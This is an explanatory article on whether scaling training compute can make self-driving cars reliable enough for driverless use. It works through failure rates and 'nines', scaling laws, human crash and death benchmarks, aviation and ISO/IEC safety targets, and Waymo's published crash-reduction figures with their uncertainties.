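# Whether more compute can make self-driving cars reliable enough for safety-critical use

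## What reliability and compute mean for a self-driving car

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Larger networks trained on more data usually perform better, but training them takes more arithmetic, or *compute*. Developers therefore have reason to ask whether enough training compute could make a car reliable enough to drive with nobody at the wheel.

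A car that drives well once can still fail far too often for safety-critical use. In around 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in a car from the project that Google had started in 2009 and that became Waymo. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the drive was perfect and that he had thought the product was close. Waymo opened its first commercial service without drivers in 2020, in a suburb of Phoenix.

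The ride misled him because a model can be far too unreliable for safe operation and still complete most short trips without a fault. A model that makes one serious error per 1,000 miles has a 99% chance of completing a ten-mile demonstration without one. In March 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the Stripe co-founder John Collison that the company's cars were covering over 4 million miles a week with no driver. At one error per 1,000 miles, a fleet of that size would make about 4,000 serious errors every week. If safe operation allows one such error in 5 million miles, more compute would have to reduce the model's error rate by a factor of 5,000.

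### Failure rates and nines

A *failure rate* is the number of failures of a stated kind per unit of exposure, such as injury crashes per million miles. The kind of failure matters as much as the rate, because the same car may brake needlessly every day but injure somebody once in a decade.

*Mean time between failures* is the inverse of the failure rate. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes it as the average time a system can operate without any failure. Mobileye says a regulator should first define a failure and then decide how often one is acceptable, using the figure for human drivers as a starting point. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who run the company, write in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024) that this measure has been a key benchmark for the industry so far.

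Engineers also count reliability in *nines*. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, one that succeeds 99% of the time has two, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. If *p* is the chance of failure in one unit of exposure, the number of nines is −log₁₀(*p*), so a 99.8% success rate is about 2.7 nines. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten.

The count means nothing until someone names the unit. Take a car that fails once per 10,000 miles, averages 20 miles an hour, makes trips of ten miles and chooses an action ten times a second:

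| Unit | Chance of failure per unit | Success | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mile | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 4.0 |
| Trip | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| Hour | 1 in 500 | 99.8% | 2.7 |
| Decision | 1 in 18 million | 99.999994% | 7.3 |

All four rows describe the same car, which has a mean time between failures of 500 hours. A developer could add more than four nines to the reported reliability by measuring it per decision instead of per hour. Differences in the number of nines are safer to compare than the number itself, because if the car improves until it fails once per 100,000 miles, every row gains exactly one nine.

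Karpathy calls improving such a system a "march of nines" and says that each nine takes the same amount of work. By his rough count, the team got through two or three during his five years at Tesla. The writer Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, attributes the equal-effort rule to workplace folklore, and that attribution seems about right. Neither man offers a measurement, and Karpathy's "work" includes engineering and testing as well as compute.

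### Supervised and driverless cars

A *supervised system* steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when needed. In a *driverless* car, nobody on board is responsible for driving. The industry calls these Level 2 and Level 4.

The crash rate of a supervised system measures the software and the driver together. If the software drifts towards a parked van and the driver pulls the wheel back, the software has failed, but the crash statistics don't record it. Without the driver, the same drift may end in a collision. A low crash rate under supervision is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform alone, unless somebody also counts the takeovers and works out which of them prevented a collision.

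Responsibility for accidents also shifts from the driver to the company when the car drives itself. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, told Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade magazine, that a company cannot let a driver use a smartphone and then blame the driver for the accident. He said the mean time between failures therefore has to be "much higher than human statistics". Dolgov similarly says that a driver-assistance product needs a "drastically lower" number of nines than a self-driving car does.

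Developers disagree about whether a supervised system can grow into a driverless one. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that route a "false summit". Dolgov was milder when he spoke to Collison, saying that the change is a qualitative jump and that the hardest parts of the two problems differ, but not that the jump is impossible. Waymo has built its business on the driverless route from the start, so it has an interest in the answer.

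Driverless cars may still get *remote assistance*, meaning that staff elsewhere advise or guide a car when it is stuck or its software has low confidence about what to do. Karpathy suspects this happens more than passengers imagine, though he told Patel that he knows no specifics about Waymo's operation.

### How a learned system turns sensor data into a path

A self-driving car starts by collecting data from its sensors. Waymo uses cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Other developers, including Tesla, rely on cameras. A network called an *encoder* condenses the data into a numerical description of the scene, which includes the locations of objects and lanes as well as learned features that have no simple name. A second network, the *decoder*, uses this description to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for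 the car over the next few seconds. Other software converts the path into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats a fraction of a second later.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer that checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi favour "end-to-end" networks, which take in raw sensor data and output steering commands directly, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's Dolgov says the company's networks are also end-to-end in training, because corrections flow back through every layer of the network. He says Waymo adds explicit objects, roads and speed limits so that engineers can check and simulate the result.

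Training usually begins with *imitation learning*, in which engineers adjust the network until the paths it predicts are close to the ones human drivers took in the same recorded situations. Dolgov described retraining a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text, to produce paths instead of sentences. Waymo published a system of this kind called EMMA. Dolgov said such a model drives "pretty darn well" in ordinary conditions but is still "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car requires.

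One reason for the shortfall is that good human drivers seldom get into bad positions, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. A car that drifts half a metre off the human's line soon reaches situations that are rare in the model's training data.

*Reinforcement learning* addresses this by letting the model drive and make its own mistakes. The training procedure gives a numerical reward for good outcomes and a penalty for bad ones, and adjusts the network to earn more reward. This requires a *simulator*, where crashes are harmless, and a way to score the driving. Waymo does the scoring with a separate model called the Critic. The simulator can also stage situations that a real fleet might not encounter for years. Waymo (2026) says that its software has driven billions of virtual miles, and shows a simulated car evading a vehicle that is heading the wrong way.

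Practice in a simulator transfers to the road only as far as the simulator behaves like the road. Waabi claims a 99.7% "realism score" for its simulator, which reflects how closely a vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving in reality. But Waabi devised the test itself, and Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi's competitors do not share similar measurements.

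### Training compute and onboard compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A developer does this computation in a data centre before the model reaches a car. *Onboard compute* is the computation the car's own computer can do while the car is driving, and power, cost and reaction time limit it. Dolgov told Collison that nothing the Waymo car needs in real time runs in the cloud.

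A larger model generally makes better use of a large training budget, but it needs more arithmetic for every decision, which can delay the car's response. At 30 miles an hour a car covers nearly seven metres in half a second, so a better answer that arrives half a second later may be less useful than a rougher one now. Waymo found vision-language models too slow for direct control and runs them beside a faster network that handles immediate reactions.

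Engineers usually get around the limit with *distillation*. They train a large "teacher" model that is too big for the car, then train a small "student" model to reproduce its output. This gives a model that fits on board some of the benefit of the large training run. Waymo says distillation gives its students "much better scaling laws", but it doesn't publish figures showing how much of the teacher's skill they retain. Any forecast of road safety based on training compute has to make an assumption about how much skill is lost.

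### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop test* gives the model a recorded scene and compares the path it predicts with the path that the vehicle or person in the recording took. A typical score is the average distance between the two, in metres. The test is easy to run and repeat, but the model's choices don't affect what happens in the scene. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video replay in which the traffic ignores what the car does. Small errors therefore cannot build on one another. The distance score also doesn't measure danger, so a path half a metre from the recorded one gets the same score whether it crosses empty road or hits a cyclist.

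In a *closed-loop test*, the model drives and the scene responds, so each action changes the next situation. If the model brakes late, for example, it ends up closer to the car ahead and faces a harder decision. In a Waymo study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran simulated 30-second scenes in which the model chose an action ten times a second. They counted a scene as failed if the model caused a collision or travelled significantly more or less far along the route than the human driver had. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but a scene can fail just because the model drove too cautiously, and the failure count has no fixed relation to injury crashes per million miles.

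### What a scaling law is

A *scaling law* is a curve that researchers fit to the errors of models of different sizes, in order to describe how the error falls as the models grow. The common form is

error = floor + *a* × compute^(−*b*)

Here *a* sets the height of the curve, *b* sets how steeply the error falls, and the *floor* is the error that remains however much compute the developer adds. When the error is far above the floor, every tenfold increase in compute cuts it by the same proportion, but close to the floor, more compute barely reduces it.

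Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, fitted curves of this family in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They varied the amount of training data and found exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35, where earlier theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. A floor can arise because a model of fixed size runs out of capacity, which a larger model would fix, or because of unpredictability in the data that no model can remove. For example, two sensible drivers at the same junction may make different choices.

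The "error" in these laws is normally an average over many predictions. A crash rate depends on a small number of very bad predictions, so a curve that fits the average error may not fit the crash rate.

### Why people expect scale to work, and why others doubt it

The expectation that more compute will make self-driving cars more reliable owes much to the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviewed 70 years of AI research and argued that general methods that use growing computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Language models then seemed to support his argument. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the models' prediction error fell with scale, following a power law across seven orders of magnitude. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling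 Laws in Autonomous Driving* reports a similar pattern for driving models.

The doubters mostly accept this history but question how much it implies about cars. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), of Mobileye, call scaling necessary but not sufficient, because rare dangerous situations have little weight in the average error that training reduces. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters still "hallucinate", and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument, since they sell systems that add other safeguards to scale. But Sutton's examples don't settle whether scale alone can make a car reliable enough. They concern which method wins in the end, and a chess program can beat the world champion while still losing some of its games.

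## How many nines driving requires

Reliability targets for driverless cars usually start from the safety record of human drivers, because that is the risk the cars would replace. In the United States, 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, while vehicles covered about 3.32 trillion miles, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the second-lowest annual rate on record. The count includes pedestrians and motorcyclists as well as people in cars, and covers anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash.

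NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) gives a newer, lower estimate of 16,750 deaths from January to June, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. The full-year 2025 rate of 1.10 is a better base for a target, because the death rate is usually lower in the first half of the year. In 2025 it was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

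### From deaths per mile to deaths per decision

A rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 30 miles an hour. A car that chooses an action ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so the rate is about 9 × 10⁻¹² deaths per decision, or one death in 109 billion decisions.

Injury crashes are far more common. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) estimates 1,676,700 of them over 3,294 billion miles, which is about one every 2 million miles. The same steps give:

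| Unit | Deaths | Nines | Injury crashes | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mile | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.0 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 |
| Ten-mile trip | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.0 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 |
| Hour at 30 mph | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 |
| Decision, ten a second | 9.2 × 10⁻¹² | 11.0 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.4 |

Matching human drivers on injury crashes therefore takes about 1.7 fewer nines than matching them on deaths, whichever unit one uses. The hourly figures also depend on the assumed speed, and would double at 60 miles an hour even though each mile would be no more dangerous.

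The eleven nines in the bottom row come from spreading each death over all the decisions between one death and the next. A driving network can meet that standard and still give more than one wrong output in 109 billion. Most wrong outputs do no harm, because the car corrects itself a moment later. The harmful ones also tend to come in runs, since a network that fails to detect a pedestrian in one camera frame will probably miss her in the next.

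*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) makes a similar calculation. It starts from one fatal crash per 250 million kilometres of human driving and assumes that a car travels one to ten metres per camera frame, which gives 25 to 250 billion frames per fatal crash. It then sets a target of 10 to 100 times safer than human driving and allots only a tenth to a half of the permitted risk to perception, because planning errors can also cause fatal crashes. The paper calls these choices "ad hoc".

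Gaining even one nine would be a large improvement by historical standards. NHTSA reported 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles in 1975 and 1.19 in 2024. Seat belts, airbags, better roads and better emergency medicine gained a little under half a nine in half a century.

### Which crashes to count

The human rate for injury crashes is less certain than the death rate, because it depends on what counts as an injury. NHTSA's figure of 1.68 million comes from police-reported crashes. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit, estimates that 3.4 million crashes in the same year caused an injury for which somebody consulted a medical professional.

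Robotaxi operators also count crashes differently from the national statistics. A collision between two cars adds one crash to the national count but involves two vehicles. An operator counts every injury crash involving one of its cars, so the matching human figure is the number of vehicles in injury crashes. For 2024 that was about 3.07 million on NHTSA's definition, or one per 1.07 million miles, and 6.2 million on NSC's, or one per 530,000 miles. The human benchmark can therefore shift by a factor of nearly four, more than half a nine, depending on which definition is used and whether crashes or vehicles are counted.

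Injury crashes are still the more practical first target because they happen often enough to measure. Waymo's fleet was covering about 4 million miles a week in March 2026, or 208 million a year. At the average human rate, vehicles covering that distance would be in nearly 200 police-reported injury crashes a year but only three or four fatal ones. An operator can learn within months whether it beats the human rate for injury crashes. Learning the same for fatal crashes takes much longer, and a good record on injuries doesn't guarantee a good record on deaths.

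### What aviation and car standards ask for

Long before anyone built a driverless car, engineers had to decide how rare a deadly failure should be. The best-known answer comes from airliners. European certification guidance, as reproduced by Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, limits each catastrophic failure condition to an average probability of 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the approximate meaning of "extremely improbable" in the rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular, *AC 25.1309-1B*, also uses average probability per flight hour.

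The widely used figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from rough estimates. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces it to the 1970s, when airliners had roughly four accidents per million hours. Regulators attributed about 10% of those, or four per 10 million hours, to aircraft systems. To improve on that, they set an objective of less than one per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each one was allotted a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

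The 10⁻⁹ limit applies separately to each way of losing an aircraft. The objective for all the aircraft's systems together was about four times better than the record at the time. Neither figure covers pilot error, which is the part of flying most like what a driving model does.

Aircraft designers reach 10⁻⁹ by using duplicate systems and backups, rather than by making one part that reliable. The European guidance is to assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the failure is not catastrophic. A car designer following the same principle would make sure that no single wrong output from a network could cause a death, which is a different task from training a network that is almost never wrong.

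The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for industrial equipment, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The highest, SIL 4, requires a rate of between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for a safety function that works continuously. SIL 3 allows ten times as many.

Carmakers use a descendant of that standard, ISO 26262. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is exposed to it, and how easily the driver or others could control it. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. At ASIL D, random hardware faults should violate a given safety goal, such as never braking hard without a reason, less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). This limit is about 33 times lower than the death rate per hour of human driving, but it covers only random hardware faults.

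### When the hardware works and the decision is wrong

Random hardware faults include a chip wearing out or a bit flipping in memory. Engineers can estimate how often these faults occur by testing components, and can add the rates together. For software, ISO 26262 prescribes a development process rather than a comparable failure rate. Developers write down requirements, trace each one to a safety goal and test the result.

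Neither part covers a network that mistakes a pale lorry for bright sky while every chip and line of code works as specified. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls the absence of faults *functional safety* and the soundness of the car's decisions *nominal safety*. It notes that a car with perfect functional safety "can still crash into everyone and everything due to bad logic". At the time, no standard covered nominal safety. More training compute mainly affects nominal safety, so an ASIL rating for the computer that runs a larger model doesn't show that the model is safe enough.

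Two later standards address the gap. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning dangers that remain when everything works as designed. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. They then look for conditions that trigger bad behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual trailer, and change the system or restrict where it may drive. They also have to run tests to find hazardous situations that nobody has listed yet. The developer must set and justify a criterion for acceptable risk, often based on human crash statistics.

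UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US safety organisation now called UL Standards & Engagement, covers driverless vehicles as a whole, including machine learning. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes that the argument must address, and the developer must keep checking its assumptions after the cars are on the road.

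Neither standard sets the number of nines required of the car's judgement. The developer proposes a number, and a regulator, a court or the public may disagree.

### The average driver and the careful driver

The simplest proposal is that an automated car should be at least as safe as the average human driver. If each automated mile replaces an average human mile, any lower death rate saves lives. Another advantage is that one can compare the target with existing records.

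Choosing which human average a self-driving car should match is difficult because death rates vary widely by state. In 2025 they ran from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The rate in Arizona, where Waymo opened its first driverless service, was 1.50. A car that matched New Mexico's rate would be more than three times as deadly per mile as one that matched Rhode Island's. Some of that gap comes from roads, speeds and distances to hospital, so a fair comparison needs human crash rates from the same places and conditions in which the self-driving car operates.

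The average also includes drunk and speeding drivers. According to NHTSA, 30% of road deaths in 2024 were in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, and 29% were in crashes in which somebody was speeding. A sober driver who doesn't speed might therefore take on more risk by switching to a self-driving car that is only as safe as the average driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires ministers to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and road safety overall will improve. The phrase resembles the test British courts already apply to careless driving, so the Act holds automated vehicles to roughly the same standard as human drivers.

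The Act gives no crash rate, but the US figures allow a rough estimate of how much stricter its standard is than average driving. Excluding alcohol-related deaths leaves 70% of the total. Also excluding speeding-related deaths leaves between 41% and 70%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. At the 2025 rate, that is 0.45 to 0.77 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 0.15 to 0.4 nines better than the average.

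The estimate is crude. It counts tired and distracted drivers as careful, which overstates the careful driver's risk. It also removes every drunk driver from the road, which understates that risk, because a careful driver, human or automated, still shares the road with them. But it suggests that a developer would need less than half a nine of extra reliability to match the careful driver rather than the average one.

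### Mobileye's thousandfold cut

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, all at Mobileye, proposed a far stricter standard of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving for machines, compared with their figure of 10⁻⁶ for human drivers. They argued that society is unlikely to tolerate deaths caused by machines the way it tolerates deaths caused by people. They based the standard on the fatality rate of airbags and on aviation standards, and compared it to the chance that a wing will come off an aircraft in flight.

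The death rate for human drivers in this argument is too high for the United States today. At the paper's assumed speed of 30 miles an hour, 10⁻⁶ per hour is 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about the US rate in 1975. Relative to the 2025 rate, the proposed cut is about 330-fold, or 2.5 nines instead of three.

The aviation comparison is also weaker than it looks. Regulators divided the total for an airliner's systems among about a hundred failure conditions, such as a wing coming off, and 10⁻⁹ is the limit for each one. Mobileye's proposal applies 10⁻⁹ to all the ways a car's driving can kill, taken together. That is a hundred times stricter than the objective for all of an airliner's systems, even though a single airliner crash can kill hundreds of people.

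A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is conceivable only for deaths that the automated car causes. As long as automated cars share the road with people, some deaths will involve them however well they drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in by traffic, which cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. They therefore define a set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, under which a car should never cause a crash and should allow for other people's reasonable mistakes.

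Mobileye also uses the target to argue against relying on test miles alone. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and in its view any change to the planning software means starting again. At its March 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet would need more than 140 years to drive that far. Mobileye proposes instead to check the planning rules mathematically and to use separate sensing systems that rarely fail together, which it says would need only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. That works only if the systems fail independently, and heavy rain can blind more than one kind of sensor.

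The remaining claim is about public tolerance. It may be right, but the authors assume it without measuring it, and their company sells an approach designed to meet the stricter target. What people will accept can also change as driverless cars become familiar.

### The case for deploying early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, made the opposite case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled US road deaths over several decades if automated cars could go on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and if they had to be 75% or 90% safer. Across a wide range of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve, the 10% threshold nearly always saved more lives, in some runs hundreds of thousands more.

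Suppose automated cars could take over a tenth of US driving. At the 2025 rate, human drivers would cause about 3,660 deaths a year over that distance, and cars 10% safer would prevent about 370 of them. If a government waits ten years for a car that is 90% safer, about 3,700 people will die whom the earlier cars would have saved. The wait gains nothing if the better car would have arrived by the same date anyway. Early deployment may even bring that date forward, since developers use experience from cars on the road to improve them.

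The conclusion could reverse if early deployment slowed later progress, for example because a bad crash led a government to ban the cars or customers to avoid them. This is close to Mobileye's worry about public tolerance, and the choice between the two positions depends heavily on how the public reacts to crashes. Waiting leads to more deaths if people judge the cars by their average record, but a stricter target may save more lives in the end if a few deaths can stop a whole programme.

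Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, and others raise a different objection, that an average can hide who bears the risk. NHTSA counted 39,254 traffic deaths in 2024, including 24,473 people inside cars, trucks and other enclosed vehicles and 8,553 pedestrians, cyclists and others on foot or roadside. If a technology cut deaths in the first group by a quarter and raised deaths in the second by a quarter, total deaths would fall by about 10%, enough to pass RAND's permissive rule. But over 2,100 more pedestrians and cyclists would die each year, most of whom would never have chosen to use the technology.

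An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures repeat. Human drivers make different mistakes in different places, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. If that software misreads one kind of roadworks, every car will tend to misread it, and a second death from that mistake will be foreseeable after the first. Few regulators would treat ten deaths from the same mistake like ten deaths from unrelated ones, even though the death rate is the same. However, a single software update can correct a shared mistake in every car.

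A stricter average doesn't answer either objection, since even when harm is very rare, most of it can fall on one group or come from one defect. Adding conditions to the target is more direct. A regulator could require that the car be no worse than human drivers for pedestrians and cyclists separately, and that the operator stop using cars in any situation where they have failed until it has fixed the cause. Much of the argument for demanding several extra nines would then no longer apply, apart from the question of what the public will accept.

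### From a rate to deaths a year

People are more likely to hear about individual deaths than about a rate, and the number of deaths depends on how far the fleet drives:

deaths per year = death rate per mile × miles per year

A fleet driving 208 million miles a year at the average human death rate would have about 2.3 deaths annually. A fleet ten times safer would have one about every four years. If cars that safe drove every mile in the United States, about 3,660 people would die each year, or ten a day, compared with about a hundred a day with human drivers now. Even at Mobileye's target, the national total would be about 110 a year, or roughly two a week.

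An operator would need to cut its death rate by a factor of 16,000, or 4.2 nines, to keep yearly deaths constant while growing from 208 million miles to the whole country's 3.32 trillion. That is more than the gap between the average human driver and Mobileye's target. No safety principle requires this reduction, because each death avoided counts the same however many cars are on the road. But a company may feel pressure to keep improving as its fleet grows, because a death rate that leads to one news story every few years at first will later lead to one every day.

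### The targets in one unit

The table below converts the targets to events per hour, assuming a speed of 30 miles an hour where one is needed. The last column applies each rate to the 111 billion hours that US vehicles would take to drive 3.32 trillion miles at that speed. The aviation, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 targets are included for scale. They limit equipment failures, many of which would not kill anyone on the road, so they are not death-rate targets for a whole car.

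For a forecast about driverless cars, the average human rate is a sensible minimum, and a rate ten times lower is a reasonable stricter case. A tenfold reduction goes well beyond the rough estimate for a careful and competent driver, and it leaves a margin for error in the human benchmark. The forecast should also include Mobileye's figure, in case the public holds machines to a far higher standard than people. That figure is 2.5 nines above the average driver, and the compute needed to reach it depends on the exponent of the scaling law.

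| Target | What counts as a failure | Rate per hour | Nines per hour | Events a year over all US driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average US driver, 2024 | Police-reported injury crash | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 | 1.7 million |
| Average US driver, 2025 | Death | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 36,600 |
| RAND's permissive rule, 10% safer | Death | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 33,000 |
| Careful and competent driver, rough estimate | Death | 1.4 to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.6 to 6.9 | 15,000 to 25,600 |
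| Airliner, all systems together | Accident caused by aircraft systems | 10⁻⁷ | 7.0 | 11,000 |
| RAND's strictest rule, 90% safer | Death | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 | 3,700 |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | Random hardware fault that violates one safety goal | 10⁻⁸ | 8.0 | 1,100 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | Dangerous failure of one safety function | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 8.0 to 9.0 | 110 to 1,100 |
| A hundred times safer than the average driver | Death | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.5 | 370 |
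| Airliner, one failure condition | Catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ | 9.0 | 110 |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Death caused by the automated car | 10⁻⁹ | 9.0 | 110 |

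## How reliable today's systems are, and how sure the figures are

Waymo publishes its crashes, crash rates and driverless mileage on its safety hub, a web page with downloadable data. As of late November, the latest data there covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo says that over that distance its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody (55 fewer).

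Reducing crashes by a fraction *r* adds −log₁₀(1 − *r*) nines of reliability. An 82% reduction leaves 18% of the crashes, a gain of about 0.75 nines over human drivers. A 95% reduction adds about 1.3 nines.

The percentages also imply that Waymo's cars had three serious crashes. If 55 fewer crashes amount to a 94.8% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58. The city figures give the same total, with one serious crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. Waymo's figures through March 2026, a 94% reduction and 47 fewer crashes, also imply three.

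The count of three could easily have been different, because serious crashes are rare and mostly unrelated to one another, so the number in a given distance varies by chance, as the *Poisson distribution* describes. A fleet that averages three per 271 million miles will sometimes have one over that distance and sometimes six. Given a count of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8. Human drivers would be expected to have 58 over the same distance, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%, or between 0.8 and 2.0 nines.

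The same calculation for the hub's main outcomes gives:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Nines gained | 95% interval, nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 1.3 | 0.8 to 2.0 |

These intervals allow only for luck in Waymo's own counts. Any error in the human benchmark comes on top.

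### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of how far people drive in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars mostly use, which excludes freeways. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, for the reason given in the previous section. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most, because crashes are usually more frequent in dense districts.

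Waymo also adjusts the human rate of injury crashes for underreporting. NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo's own count comes from the reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a 2021 rule on crashes involving automated vehicles. The count includes every crash that hurt anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of fault.

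Without the under-reporting correction, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%, or 0.58 of a nine. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities, so a national correction could be wrong for any one of them. But the airbag benchmark has no such correction and still gives an 82% reduction, so the correction is unlikely to have produced the result. The correction matters more for claims about absolute numbers. When Waymo announced the June data, it said that "at least 841 people" avoided injury, assuming one injured person per prevented crash. "At least" is too strong, because without the correction the estimate would be about 513 prevented crashes.

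The choice of area has a larger effect. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. In the other four areas together, the reduction is 73%, or 0.57 of a nine.

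Waymo's combined benchmark of 3.77 per million miles is also about four times the national rate for vehicles in police-reported injury crashes, which is one per 1.07 million miles. Waymo's 0.67 would be only 28% lower than that national rate. Waymo rightly advises against this comparison, because the national average includes many freeway miles, where injuries are rare. But the difference between the two rates does mean that nobody should apply the 82% reduction to all American driving. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow.

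The serious-injury figure may miss some crashes, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it is classed that way in the police report, which Waymo has to obtain through a public records request. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it relies on police reports to match the source of the human figure. If a report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash "unknown". If three such crashes turned out to be serious, the count would double and the reduction would fall to about 90%. However, Waymo doesn't correct the human benchmark for serious crashes that were never reported to the police, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

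The comparison leaves out some crashes. If a Waymo car brakes abruptly and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the hub doesn't count the crash, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. The hub does count collisions with a Waymo car that has stopped in the road. The figures cover the whole service, including remote assistance, not just the driving software.

Insurance claims can be used to check safety without relying on police reports. Waymo also took part in a study of claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered 25 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human-driven cars. When the comparison included only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newer age of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

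### An outside check on Waymo's record

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

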